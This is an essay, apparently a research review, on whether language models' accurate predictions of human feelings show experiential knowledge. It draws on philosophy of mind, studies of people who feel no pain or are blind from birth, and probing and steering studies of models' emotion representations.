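Philosophers usually define Mary's physical knowledge so that it leaves out anything people can say only in terms of what an experience is like, but a language model's training data is full of such statements. In 1925, the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel who could see the structure of ammonia but could not predict its smell "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". Language models haven't smelled ammonia, but their training data includes descriptions of the smell by people who have.

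The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that other people's descriptions can't always teach you what an experience is like. One of her examples is the durian fruit. Other people can warn you that it smells of dead rats, or that everyone either loves or hates it. But according to *Transformative Experience* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, you can't learn from such testimony what it is like to taste durian or how you will value the experience. Paul calls the change that comes from tasting it epistemic transformation. On The Tim Ferriss Show (2025), she compared it to seeing red for the first time.

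Other experiences also change what a person cares about. Paul's standard example is becoming a parent, and her most extreme is accepting Dracula's invitation to become a vampire. Paul (2019) points out that you could know as much about vampires as any human can and still not know what being one is like. She therefore questions how anyone could make such a choice rationally by imagining the outcomes and picking the best one.

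Part of Paul's claim about durian is testable. A researcher could tell a model which foods you like and how other people rated durian, then ask it to predict your rating. A correct prediction of 3 out of 10 would have given you a good reason to avoid the fruit, although neither you nor the model knew how it tasted. Paul could still be right that you can only learn how durian tastes by tasting it.

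A correct prediction is less helpful for deciding whether to become a parent. If a model correctly predicts that you would rate your life 8 out of 10 after having a child, that rating would reflect a parent's priorities, which may differ from your present ones. You can't determine from the prediction whether you should want to become a person with those priorities.

### Three explanations

A model might score well because it has experiential knowledge, because it has learned a theory of emotion, or because it only repeats familiar pairings of events and emotion words. The last two are both forms of description fluency.

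In the version of Amy's story where she wanted the private college, a model that repeats familiar pairings would probably answer "disappointed" because of the rejection. A model with a learned theory could answer "relieved". Someone with experiential knowledge might also answer "relieved", because they remember feeling a similar relief.

A good score on cases like this one is therefore evidence against simple repetition. It doesn't show that a model has felt anything, because a learned theory leads to the same answer as a memory of being relieved.

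The explanations can also be true together. A person might use a familiar pairing for a birthday party, a general rule for a colleague's promotion and her own memories for a divorce. A model could likewise repeat pairings in common situations and use a learned theory in rarer ones. Pairings and theories differ partly in degree, since a large enough collection of pairings, with rules for combining them, starts to become a theory.

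### The argument that models have access to feelings

The simplest argument from good scores to experiential knowledge goes like this:

1. Language models predict people's feelings as well as people do.
2. Only something with access to feelings could do that.
3. Therefore, language models have access to feelings.

The claim that language models accurately predict human feelings is only partly true. Their ratings often closely match people's average ratings, and they can identify a writer's feelings from text about as well as a stranger can. But they are poor at predicting how ratings differ between age groups, and no good study shows that they can predict how people will feel months after an event.

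The claim that accuracy requires access to experience is much weaker, because systems that nobody thinks have experiences can also predict feelings. POPS, a program that learned from patients' records, predicted pain after surgery more accurately than clinicians did. In the study of life satisfaction, ordinary regression predicted people's answers better than all four language models did.

Each of these programs learned from thousands of ratings how to answer one question. A language model can answer questions about almost any event, including many for which it has probably never seen a rating. That is harder to explain, and it is a good reason to reject simple repetition as the explanation. But the model could still be relying on descriptions in its training data, written by people who had the feelings, much as someone who has never been to Naples can give good directions there using a map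 made by people who have.

The argument also depends on an ambiguity in the word "access". If access means having read about feelings, accurate predictions plausibly require it, but then nobody disputes the conclusion. If access means knowing what a feeling is like, the conclusion would be important, but POPS and the regression show that accurate predictions don't always require that knowledge.

### The argument that models only handle descriptions

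The opposing argument starts from how people make their predictions:

1. People predict others' feelings by simulating them with their own emotions.
2. Language models have no emotions.
3. Therefore, language models only handle descriptions of feelings.

The claim about people comes from simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced in 1986 and Alvin Goldman developed. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simulation theory* (2000), the theory holds that people understand others by reusing the mental resources behind their own thoughts and emotions. To predict how Amy feels about her rejection, you imagine being rejected yourself and use your own emotional response as the answer.

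Goldman and Gordon disagree about how simulation works, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains. In Goldman's version, you imitate Amy's feeling in yourself, recognize it as disappointment and judge that Amy is disappointed. Gordon thinks you don't need to identify your own feeling first. You imagine being Amy, as an actor becomes a character, and imagining this already represents her state of mind. Both versions require the person making the prediction to have emotional responses of their own.

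The main rival to simulation theory is theory-theory, which holds that people apply a body of general knowledge about minds, mostly without being aware of it. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols illustrate the difference with an aeroplane. To predict how it will behave in certain weather, you could calculate its behaviour from aerodynamics or build a model of the plane and test it. Theory-theory says that people understand one another in something like the first way. Simulation theory says they use something like the second, except that they don't need to build a model because they can use their own minds.

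Some of the best evidence for simulation concerns disgust. A 2003 brain-scanning study found that part of the left anterior insula was active both when people inhaled foul smells and when they watched videos of disgusted faces. People with Huntington's disease, which damages the brain, often have difficulty both experiencing disgust and recognising it in faces, even though they still know about disgust and can perceive the faces. But they can recognise disgust from visual cues other than the face. Luca Barlassina concludes that people use both simulation and theory to recognise disgust.

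This evidence may not apply to the tests that language models take. Most of those tests use written stories, and a reader can tell that a man who finds a worm in his salad is disgusted without seeing his face. If people with Huntington's disease can recognize disgust without simulation when there are other visual cues, they may also be able to do so from text, though the studies of faces don't show this.

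Simulation theorists also argue that rules have too many exceptions. Suppose you know that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar. If he finds one today, you can infer that he is happy without simulating anything. But if he has just watched his sister drop the dollar and start crying, you will probably realise that he may not be happy, even though nobody taught you a rule for that case. Simulation theorists suggest that you notice the exception by putting yourself in Jimmy's place.

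Language models handle many such exceptions, including cases where someone is relieved to be rejected by a college. If they do this without having emotions, knowledge learned from text can cover more exceptions than simulation theorists might have expected. People might not work the same way, since they could still find it easier to imagine being Jimmy.

Simulation also seems unsuited to some predictions. Heal, who defends the theory, limits it to states that follow rationally from one another, as when someone who wants sushi and believes a restaurant will deliver it decides to call. She says you need information about a drug to predict what it will do to someone's mind. By the same reasoning, you would probably need information to predict how much a laser pulse hurts, and your own past burns would be only one source of it.

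Most researchers now think that people use a mixture of simulation and theory, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. So it's too simple to say that people predict feelings by simulating them. Even if everyone did, there could still be other accurate ways to predict them. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary character, Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner, who can picture a banana by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of how vision works, without reusing her visual system. A model could similarly predict how people feel without simulating anything.

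Many people accept that models have no emotions, but test scores can't establish this, and research on what happens inside models is more direct evidence. The argument would also work with the weaker claim that any emotions models have are unlike ours. Simulation works because people are similar to each other, so your disappointment is a good guide to Amy's. A model with emotions unlike ours could not use them to predict human feelings in this way.

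Dennett objected to simulation theory by arguing that if you imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what you imagine depends on what you know about physics, so you are really applying a theory. He thought the same was true of imagining another person. Heal and Goldman replied that people don't need a theory of one another because they already work in similar ways. But a language model differs greatly from a person, so it may be more like someone imagining a bridge. That is a good reason to think models rely on a theory, unless training on human writing has somehow made them work as we do.

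### Whether the descriptions are about feelings

To say that models "only" handle descriptions could mean that they have never felt what the words describe or, more strongly, that the words, as models use them, aren't about feelings at all. The best-known argument for the stronger claim is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus thought experiment from 2020. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells a version in which two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. If one of them wrote that she was lonely, the octopus could send back something comforting, though it would have learned only patterns in signals.

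Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argue that the octopus can't learn this relation from signals alone. They expected it to fail at questions about objects it had never seen, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. These answers weaken the prediction, but Bender and Koller could still be right that the octopus doesn't mean anything by its messages.

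Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models' words can refer to things in the world, even if those models learned only from text. They separate reference, which connects the word "Paris" to the city, from links between words and sensory experience. A link between "dog" and a mental image of a dog doesn't explain how either is about real dogs, so they think giving a model pictures or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They put more weight on training with human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers adjust the model to fit those judgments. In their view, this can give a model's internal states the kind of causal history that reference requires.

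Some researchers draw conclusions about language models without claiming that the models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what those conclusions then achieve, since models might succeed just as well even if their words don't refer to anything. The question is hard to answer for predictions of feelings, because a high score doesn't show whether a model's word "grief" refers to grief or just has the right relations to words such as "loss" and "funeral".

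But even if models' words refer to feelings, that doesn't give models experiential knowledge. Mary could use the word "red" to refer to red while she was still in her room. David Chalmers has argued that a mind could think without any senses. Such a mind could perhaps think about pain and predict what people say about it, but that doesn't mean it would know how pain feels.

### Empathy without feeling

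Critics of AI empathy can accept that models predict feelings well. *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023) takes one of the best-known positions against AI empathy. In a talk reported in The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), Anat Perry said that AI can give accurate responses and suggest what someone might be feeling, but can't truly understand what it is like to be human. She thinks people value human empathy partly because it takes effort. A friend who listens for an hour has chosen to give you that hour, whereas a chatbot can respond to anyone with almost no effort.

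Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argue that AI can't replace human empathy in healthcare (*In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, 2021). According to San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), they say that simulating empathy with AI is impossible, because AI can't experience emotion, and immoral, because patients in distress deserve human empathy. Neither claim is about how accurately a model can tell when a patient is frightened.

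*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI's expressions of empathy affect people, rather than whether AI can be empathic. It cites a study in which healthcare professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as having a better bedside manner than doctors' answers. In the researchers' own tests, ChatGPT didn't tire of expressing empathy or favour one group over another. The paper also warns that unconditional support could encourage harmful behaviour, and that people may come to expect the same endless patience from one another.

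Their argument is only a partial answer to Perry and to Montemayor and colleagues. The professionals who preferred ChatGPT's answers weren't the patients, and Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that recipients may react differently. Recipients' beliefs about the source also matter. In experiments that the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes, people rated messages that expressed shared feelings or concern as more empathic when told a human had written them.

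*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes an explanation for this preference. When a person responds with empathy, the recipient learns something about how close the two of them are and whether that person will be there in future. The recipient learns less from the same words if they come from a machine that responds to everyone. On this account, even if a model identified someone's feelings perfectly, its sympathy would be worth less to them than a friend's, because the friend's sympathy is also evidence of commitment.

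## How well people predict feelings they have never had

A few people have never felt pain, so researchers can test whether predicting a feeling accurately requires having had it. If it does, these people should be bad at judging how much things hurt. They have had to learn about pain from others, much as Mary learned about color in her black-and-white room. But Mary knows every physical fact about color. People who have never felt pain lack such complete knowledge of it, so they are a more realistic comparison for a language model than she is.

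### Judging pain without having felt it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, grow up largely without the pain that cuts and burns normally cause. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer compared patients with the condition to people who feel pain normally. Both groups rated how painful imaginary situations described in words would be, judged pain from facial expressions, and rated painful events in video clips that left out the victim's visible and audible reactions.

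The patients' ratings of the described situations did not differ from the other group's, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched the videos, the patients gave lower ratings than the other group, disagreed more with one another and had weaker emotional reactions.

Language models are usually given the task on which the patients did best, judging how painful an injury is from a description. A person can do this using what others have said about such injuries, so a model whose answers matched people's would not have shown that it knows what pain feels like. However, the situations were imaginary, so the patients' answers matched those of other onlookers and could not be checked against pain that anyone felt. The condition is also so rare that studies of it are small and could miss a moderate difference between patients and other people.

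First-hand experience might help people judge the pain shown in the videos. Someone who has shut a finger in a door can watch it happen to a stranger and wince before the stranger makes a sound. A patient who has never felt pain has to recognise the event, remember that people find it painful and estimate how painful it is. A written description makes this easier because the writer has already picked out what matters.

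Among the patients, but not the other group, judgements of pain from both faces and videos were strongly related to affective empathy. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people who lack pain may greatly underestimate it in others, especially without emotional cues, unless they have enough empathy to make up for it. Alternatively, empathic patients may have learned more because they have spent years paying closer attention to how people react when they are hurt.

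The study is good evidence that people can judge pain without having felt much of it. But these patients have felt fear, grief and disgust, and they may use those feelings to understand a pain they have never had. That makes them an imperfect stand-in for a language model, and the study doesn't show whether something with no feelings at all could also judge pain.

Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron followed this up in 2009 with brain scans. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex are active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. The patients, who had felt little pain themselves, showed normal activity in both regions when they saw others in pain, according to CNRS's *Can we share a pain we never felt?* (2009). This counts against taking the overlap as a sign that observers partly relive their own pain, as supporters of simulation theory could.

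The patients may have reached the same result in a different way. The British Psychological Society reports that, only in the patients, empathy scores correlated with activity in midline brain regions that people use to take someone else's perspective. Danziger and colleagues suggested that perspective-taking could make up for not being able to simulate how the pain feels. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* also points out that the insula and cingulate may respond to anything important or alarming, not just to pain. In that case, normal activity there would be weak evidence that the patients shared anyone's pain.

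The hypnosis study instead reduced pain in people who normally feel it. According to its title, their brains then responded less to other people's pain. People who can feel pain may therefore use their own ability to feel it when they watch someone get hurt, even though the patients managed largely without it.

Like the patients, everyone lacks experience of some feelings that other people have. Marco Loggia, a brain-imaging researcher, commented on the 2009 study in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*. He asked how a man can understand menstrual pain, and suggested that the brain regions the patients used may make this possible.

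### Colour knowledge in people born blind

Colour is a useful second case because someone blind from birth can't learn about it by touch, smell or taste. Nearly all they know about it comes from what people say.

According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They can also make causal inferences about colour. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that blind people also know about objects and events that sighted people usually learn about by looking, and that their knowledge strongly resembles sighted people's.

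Some of what blind people learn is closer to a feeling than to a fact. Sighted people tend to judge that red is heavier than yellow, though no one teaches them this. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age made the same judgement, but less strongly. Language may therefore carry part of an association that seeing strengthens.

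The study that comes closest to testing predictions of feeling is *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*. It found that colour-blind people linked colours to emotions in much the same way as people with normal colour vision, whether they saw patches of colour or only the names. The study concludes that the associations probably come from language and knowledge. But people with red-green colour blindness still see many colours, so this is a weaker test than total blindness would be.

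There are also gaps in what blind people learn. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to compare animals by features such as size, shape and colour. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. The paper also describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

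Language can easily convey that sighted people think of bears as larger than cows. Sighted people probably don't say so often, because the people they talk to already share the impression, and this probably explains the gap. A language model could similarly miss things about a feeling that people who have had it find too obvious to write down. If so, its errors would be on points that nearly everyone agrees about, and researchers could correct many of them by telling the model what it missed.

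These studies also bear on embodied cognition, a family of theories in which understanding a word involves partly re-creating the relevant sights, movements or sensations. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* describes three possibilities: re-creating the experience might be necessary for understanding, useful but unnecessary, or of no use. For both pain and colour, the evidence best fits the second, because people without the experience get most answers right but sometimes give weaker or less consistent ones.

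### Predicting from a stranger's report

Even people who can have a feeling may predict it better from someone else's report than from their own imagination. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues tested this in a 2009 paper, quoted in Bownds's *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes the experiment, in which 33 female students each had a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Each woman first predicted how much she would enjoy the date. Some had seen the man's photograph and a profile he had written, while others had learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. After predicting, but before meeting him, each woman got the information she had missed, so they all went into the date with the same kinds of information.

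The women who used another woman's report made errors about half as large. This comparison includes 25 women, probably because the other eight supplied the first reports. That is a small sample, but a second experiment with 88 students gave the same result. The students predicted how they would feel after a fellow student evaluated them, and their predictions were more accurate when they knew how someone else had felt than when they saw the evaluation.

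Walsh and Ayton's *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (2009) says that three-quarters of participants expected information about the date to give more accurate forecasts than another woman's report. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) adds that even afterwards, both groups said they would prefer the profile and photograph for their next date.

Another person's report can help because it includes the effects of things the forecaster doesn't know about. In a 2006 experiment that Walsh and Ayton describe, people received a prize and then had to do a tedious task. New participants who knew what the prize was mispredicted their feelings, probably because they imagined the prize but not the boredom. Those who saw only an earlier participant's rating predicted accurately, without knowing what the event was.

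Gilbert and colleagues point out that copying a stranger works when people differ little and imagination is inaccurate, and fails when the opposite is true. They argue that people differ less than they think, since nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies. The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. Suppose people's ratings of the same event have a variance of σ², and a forecaster predicts her own rating by averaging the ratings of *n* randomly chosen strangers. Her mean squared error is

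MSE = σ² (1 + 1/n)

The σ² term arises because she differs from the average person, and the σ²/n term because the strangers she happened to ask also differ from the average. If σ is 2 points on a 10-point scale, her typical error (the square root of the MSE) is 2.8 points with one stranger, 2.1 with ten and 2.0 with an unlimited number. If her imagination is typically off by 2.5 points, she should trust it over one stranger but not over ten.

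A language model has learned from the reports of many strangers, so for common events it could get close to the 2-point limit and predict people's feelings better than they do themselves, without imagining anything. To get below that limit, it would have to know how the person differs from others, which is what models have been worst at.

Predicting feelings about the speed dates was also easier than answering most questions people ask a model, because each woman's report was about the same man, on a date of the same length. A model usually has reports only of similar events, and has to judge how similar they are. Gilbert adds that the other person's experience should be recent, because people are poor at remembering how happy they were. People write much of what they say about their feelings long afterwards.

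Walsh and Ayton, who were not part of Gilbert's team, tested how people use such reports when they also know what the event is. They asked 639 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine living with a chronic illness for a year and predict their happiness from 1 to 9. Some read about kidney disease and dialysis. Others read only that ten people with an unnamed condition had an average happiness of 6.5, which was the real average for ten kidney patients. A third group got both. The group that saw only the average made the predictions closest to 6.5, but still expected to be less happy than the patients were. The predictions furthest from 6.5 came from the group that saw only the description.

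Walsh and Ayton count a prediction as more accurate the closer it is to 6.5, since none of the students went on to develop the illness. This makes the test partly circular, because anyone who repeated the 6.5 on the page would have scored perfectly. The students' average age was 21, and a student who starts dialysis might be less happy than the patients in the sample. The experiment is better evidence that people discount other people's reports than that the reports were right.

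### Imagining someone's perspective and asking about it

People often try to work out what someone else feels by imagining being them. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) describes 25 experiments that tested whether this makes people more accurate. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, and predicted which films or activities someone would like. The researchers asked some of them to imagine being the other person.

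When the researchers described these tests to 336 other people, 68% expected the instruction to help. Across all the experiments, it slightly reduced accuracy, by 0.23 standard deviations. The instruction made people rely less on their own opinions, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples, together for ten years on average, predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion. Some predictors first spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the time asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

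| Before predicting | Correlation with partner's answers | Average error on a 7-point scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 0.50 | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 0.39 | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 0.65 | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 0.66 | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
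| Asked about every statement | 0.81 | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Unsurprisingly, people did better after hearing the answers, but asking about half the statements didn't improve their predictions of the other half. Eyal and colleagues had chosen unrelated statements, so an answer to one gave no clue about the others. Feelings are probably more connected. For example, someone who learns that a friend dreads parties can guess how she feels about weddings.

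These were opinions rather than feelings, and people who got no instruction may have imagined their partner's perspective anyway. Even so, the experiments weaken the idea that people, unlike language models, have a good inner method for simulating others. If people had such a method, using it more deliberately should have made their predictions more accurate.

The same thing seems to happen with models. Sun and colleagues found that a person's own explanation of an event improved the models' predictions, while the models' own explanations usually made the predictions worse. A predictor that has only other people's reports can gain a lot from one report by the person whose feelings it is predicting. A chatbot can often ask for that report during a conversation.

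### When having had the feeling doesn't help

When people are calm, they tend to underestimate how strong a feeling is, even if they have had it before. Psychologists call this a hot-cold empathy gap. Nearly everyone has been left out of something, for example, but people tend to underestimate how much exclusion hurts when they aren't feeling it.

Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes five experiments in which Loran Nordgren, Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald studied this gap for social pain. They used Cyberball, a computer game in which participants think they are tossing a ball with two other people but are really playing with a program. Some participants got a third of the throws, while others were excluded and got only a tenth. Everyone then rated how they would feel about several unpleasant events. The excluded participants expected to feel worse than the others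 did about not being invited to a party and being turned down for a date. They didn't expect to feel worse about events that involved disappointment, anger or fear, so the game hadn't just put them in a bad mood.

Higher ratings are not necessarily more accurate. A person who has just been snubbed might exaggerate how much a missed party hurts, and this experiment had no ratings from people actually feeling that hurt to compare with the predictions. The same limitation applies to an experiment in which middle-school teachers thought a bullied girl was in more pain if they had just been excluded themselves.

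In another experiment, one participant played the game, got few throws and reported how much pain they felt, while an observer watched. Observers who believed they were on a different team from the player underestimated the pain the player reported, but observers who believed they were on the same team did not. The two groups of observers presumably had similar past experience of exclusion, so whether they could use it seems to have depended on whether they identified with the player.

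People also underestimated their own past pain. A week after the game, those who had been excluded remembered their mood as significantly better than they had reported at the time, while those who had been included remembered theirs accurately. Most studies of remembered feelings find the opposite error, so exclusion may be an exception. Nordgren gives childbirth as another example of this underestimation, because even women who have given birth several times often plan to do without anaesthesia, then ask for it during labour.

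These findings suggest that someone who knew from first-hand experience exactly how exclusion felt last week may be unable to use that knowledge today. A language model has probably learned from text written by people who were still upset and by people who had calmed down. If it could tell the two kinds of text apart, it could in principle correct for the difference better than a calm person relying on memory.

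Experience can even make people less sympathetic. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, found that people who had got through a distressing experience judged someone who failed to cope with a similar one more harshly than did people who had never had the experience or were still going through it. In one of their studies, 323 people read about a bullied teenager who either coped or lashed out violently. According to Quartz's *The science of empathy*, people who had been bullied were more compassionate than others towards the teenager who coped, but the least compassionate towards the one who lashed out.

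Quartz gives two explanations. People forget how distressing the hardship was, which is a hot-cold empathy gap. They also think that because they overcame it, others can too. Only someone who has been through the hardship can make this second mistake, because it comes from treating their own case as typical.

Ruttan and colleagues measured compassion, though, and the teenager was fictional. A formerly bullied reader could have judged his distress perfectly and still thought he had no excuse for violence. People who have been bullied may also differ from others in ways unrelated to what they learned from it, whereas Nordgren's team could assign exclusion at random. Nordgren co-wrote both sets of studies, so neither set independently confirms the other.

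If the explanation is right, it is also a reason to be careful about which reports a predictor relies on. Someone who asks one survivor how bad a hardship was will get a faded memory of a case that turned out well. Collecting thousands of such accounts would average out the differences between survivors, but it wouldn't correct an error that most of them share, and people who never recovered may have written less about their hardship.

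## What models learn about sensation and emotion from text

People who are blind from birth learn a lot about colour from what others say. Researchers have asked how much language models, which are trained mostly on text, learn about sensations in the same way. They have also looked inside them to find out whether the models' predictions of human feelings depend on general representations of emotion or on familiar patterns of words.

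### Sensory judgments from written descriptions

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. People had judged real colours, sounds and tastes in experiments, but the models got only written descriptions, such as web colour codes. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten of the model's answers for each pair.

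| What the pairs differed in | Model | Correlation with people | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 | New |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | Already published |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 | Already published |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 | New |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | Already published |
| Timbre (the sound of different instruments) | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | Already published |

The models did best on qualities that are easy to write as numbers. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue, and the tones in the loudness data ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels. Subtracting one decibel figure from another could rank those pairs sensibly, and it requires no knowledge of what loudness is like. Tastes and instruments have only names, such as "quinine" and "oboe", which give much less information about how similar they are. The human data for tastes and instruments may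 also have been noisier.

People generally hear notes as less alike the further apart they are, but two notes exactly an octave apart sound especially similar. The models' ratings showed the same jump in similarity at the octave, which subtracting one frequency from the other can't fully explain. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, its explanation mentioned octaves and frequency ratios, which it could have learned about from writing on music.

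Marjieh and colleagues say that GPT-4 performed as well as people on the two new datasets, because its correlations were at least as high as those between two halves of the human raters (0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants). Some of the picture studies made the same generous comparison. If those figures are plain correlations between halves, a perfect predictor could reach about 0.97 for pitch and 0.79 for consonants, so GPT-4 was close to the limit only for pitch.

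The researchers also asked people and models to name 330 colours. In Russian, which has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, GPT-4 used both words, as Russian speakers do. It was given the same colour codes in English and Russian, so it must have learned this distinction from how Russian speakers write. It was less accurate about where one colour ends and another begins. For example, it called 46 colours turquoise, while English speakers mostly chose that name for only 15.

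### Sensory and motor features of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with people on 18 kinds of rating for about 4,400 words. Seven were fairly abstract, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easy it is to imagine. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movements of different parts of the body.

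The researchers asked the models how much "human beings" experience something, because their original question, how much "you" experience it, kept producing replies that the models had no body. The answers are therefore predictions about people.

All four models matched human ratings more closely on the abstract dimensions than on the sensory and motor ones. GPT-4's correlation with average human ratings, for example, was 0.93 for valence but 0.66 for how much people experience something through their hands and arms. However, it was only 0.64 for arousal, which is also an abstract dimension. People disagree more about arousal, so Xu and colleagues also compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well individual people agreed with each other.

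By this standard, GPT-4 was no worse than another person on all seven abstract ratings, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. The other three models didn't meet it for any sense or body part. The title is therefore too strong for GPT-4. In an earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the four senses were touch, sight, taste and interoception (sensing the inside of one's own body, as in hunger). Interoception is probably the sense closest to emotion, so it matters that GPT-4 did well on it. But the standard is easy to meet, because one person's ratings are noisy.

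These models date from 2023, but Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement was hardest for the models either because people write about it less or because learning about it requires a body. More text could fix the problem only if the first explanation is right.

### What images added

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. In the earlier version of the study, the models' ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation with human ratings of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. Across all 18 ratings, GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on those related to vision. How closely a rating was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

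GPT-4's improvement may not be due to its training on images. It differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about their training to isolate the effect of images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's correlation was 0.15 higher than the other models' average for colour, but 0.16 higher for pitch and for taste, which models can't learn directly from pictures. They attribute the improvement to richer training on text.

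In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the 2025 study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that images helped but ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If people describe what they see in enough detail, a model trained on those descriptions learns indirectly from their eyesight. Images could help by giving a model more information about how things look, without giving it the experience of seeing them.

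### Why the two results differ

Marjieh and colleagues asked models to compare two stimuli within one sense, and gave them a precise description of each stimulus and examples of how people had used the scale, whereas Xu and colleagues asked how much each sense contributes to people's experience of thousands of ordinary words. A person blind from birth might similarly know that orange lies between red and yellow, but be unsure how much sighted people rely on sight when they experience a market.

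Some of the gap on sensory and motor ratings may come from how models use the scale. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, models improved substantially after further training on some of the human ratings. That training may have taught them how people answer such questions, but it may also have given them information missing from their earlier training, since the ratings came from people with bodies.

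The form of the question also seems to matter. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, and found that 21 models' answers differed consistently from people's. Yet it also found features related to the senses, internal states and social life inside Google's Gemma models. Models may therefore represent some of this information without using it the way people do in free answers.

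Models seem to learn from text how sensations relate to each other, but less about how strongly people connect a word with a smell or a movement. Pleasantness is among the things they learn best, so a model can accurately predict how pleasant people find the word "flower" even if it is worse at predicting how much smell contributes to their experience of a flower.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

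As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers use probing to test whether these numbers contain a particular piece of information, such as how pleasant an event was for the person describing it. They train a simple formula, called a probe, to estimate the pleasantness rating:

estimate = v · x + b

Here *x* is the list of activations, *v* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. If the estimates are accurate for new sentences, the activations contain information about pleasantness, but the model might not use that information in its answer.

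Steering tests whether it does. Researchers treat the weights as a direction, add some of that direction to the activations and let the model continue:

x ← x + β · v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of *v* and β sets the size of the change. Suppose a model had only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and a constant of 0. The probe's estimate would be 2. Steering with β = 3 changes the activations to 3.8 and 3.4, and the estimate to 5. The text the model has read is still the same, so any change in its answer must come from the change in its activations.

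### Changing the emotion predicted for a person

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues applied these methods to short descriptions of real events from the same collection as the funeral example. They studied ten open models. For each model, they analysed only the events where it had correctly predicted the writer's emotion, which left at least 2,700 of the 6,800.

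Researchers copied activations from a model's processing of one event into its processing of another. When they did this in the middle layers, the predicted emotion often changed to that of the first event. As a check, they gave one model a similar prompt that asked for the first word of each description instead of the emotion. The final layers mattered most for that task, so the middle layers seem to have been important for emotion in particular, not for answering any question in that format.

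The researchers then steered Llama 3.2 1B using a direction for each appraisal, after removing the part it shared with the others so that they could change one appraisal at a time. When they increased pleasantness, the model predicted joy and pride more often. It predicted more anger when they increased other people's responsibility for the event, and more guilt when they decreased it. When they increased pleasantness and decreased other people's responsibility together, the model predicted more pride and no joy.

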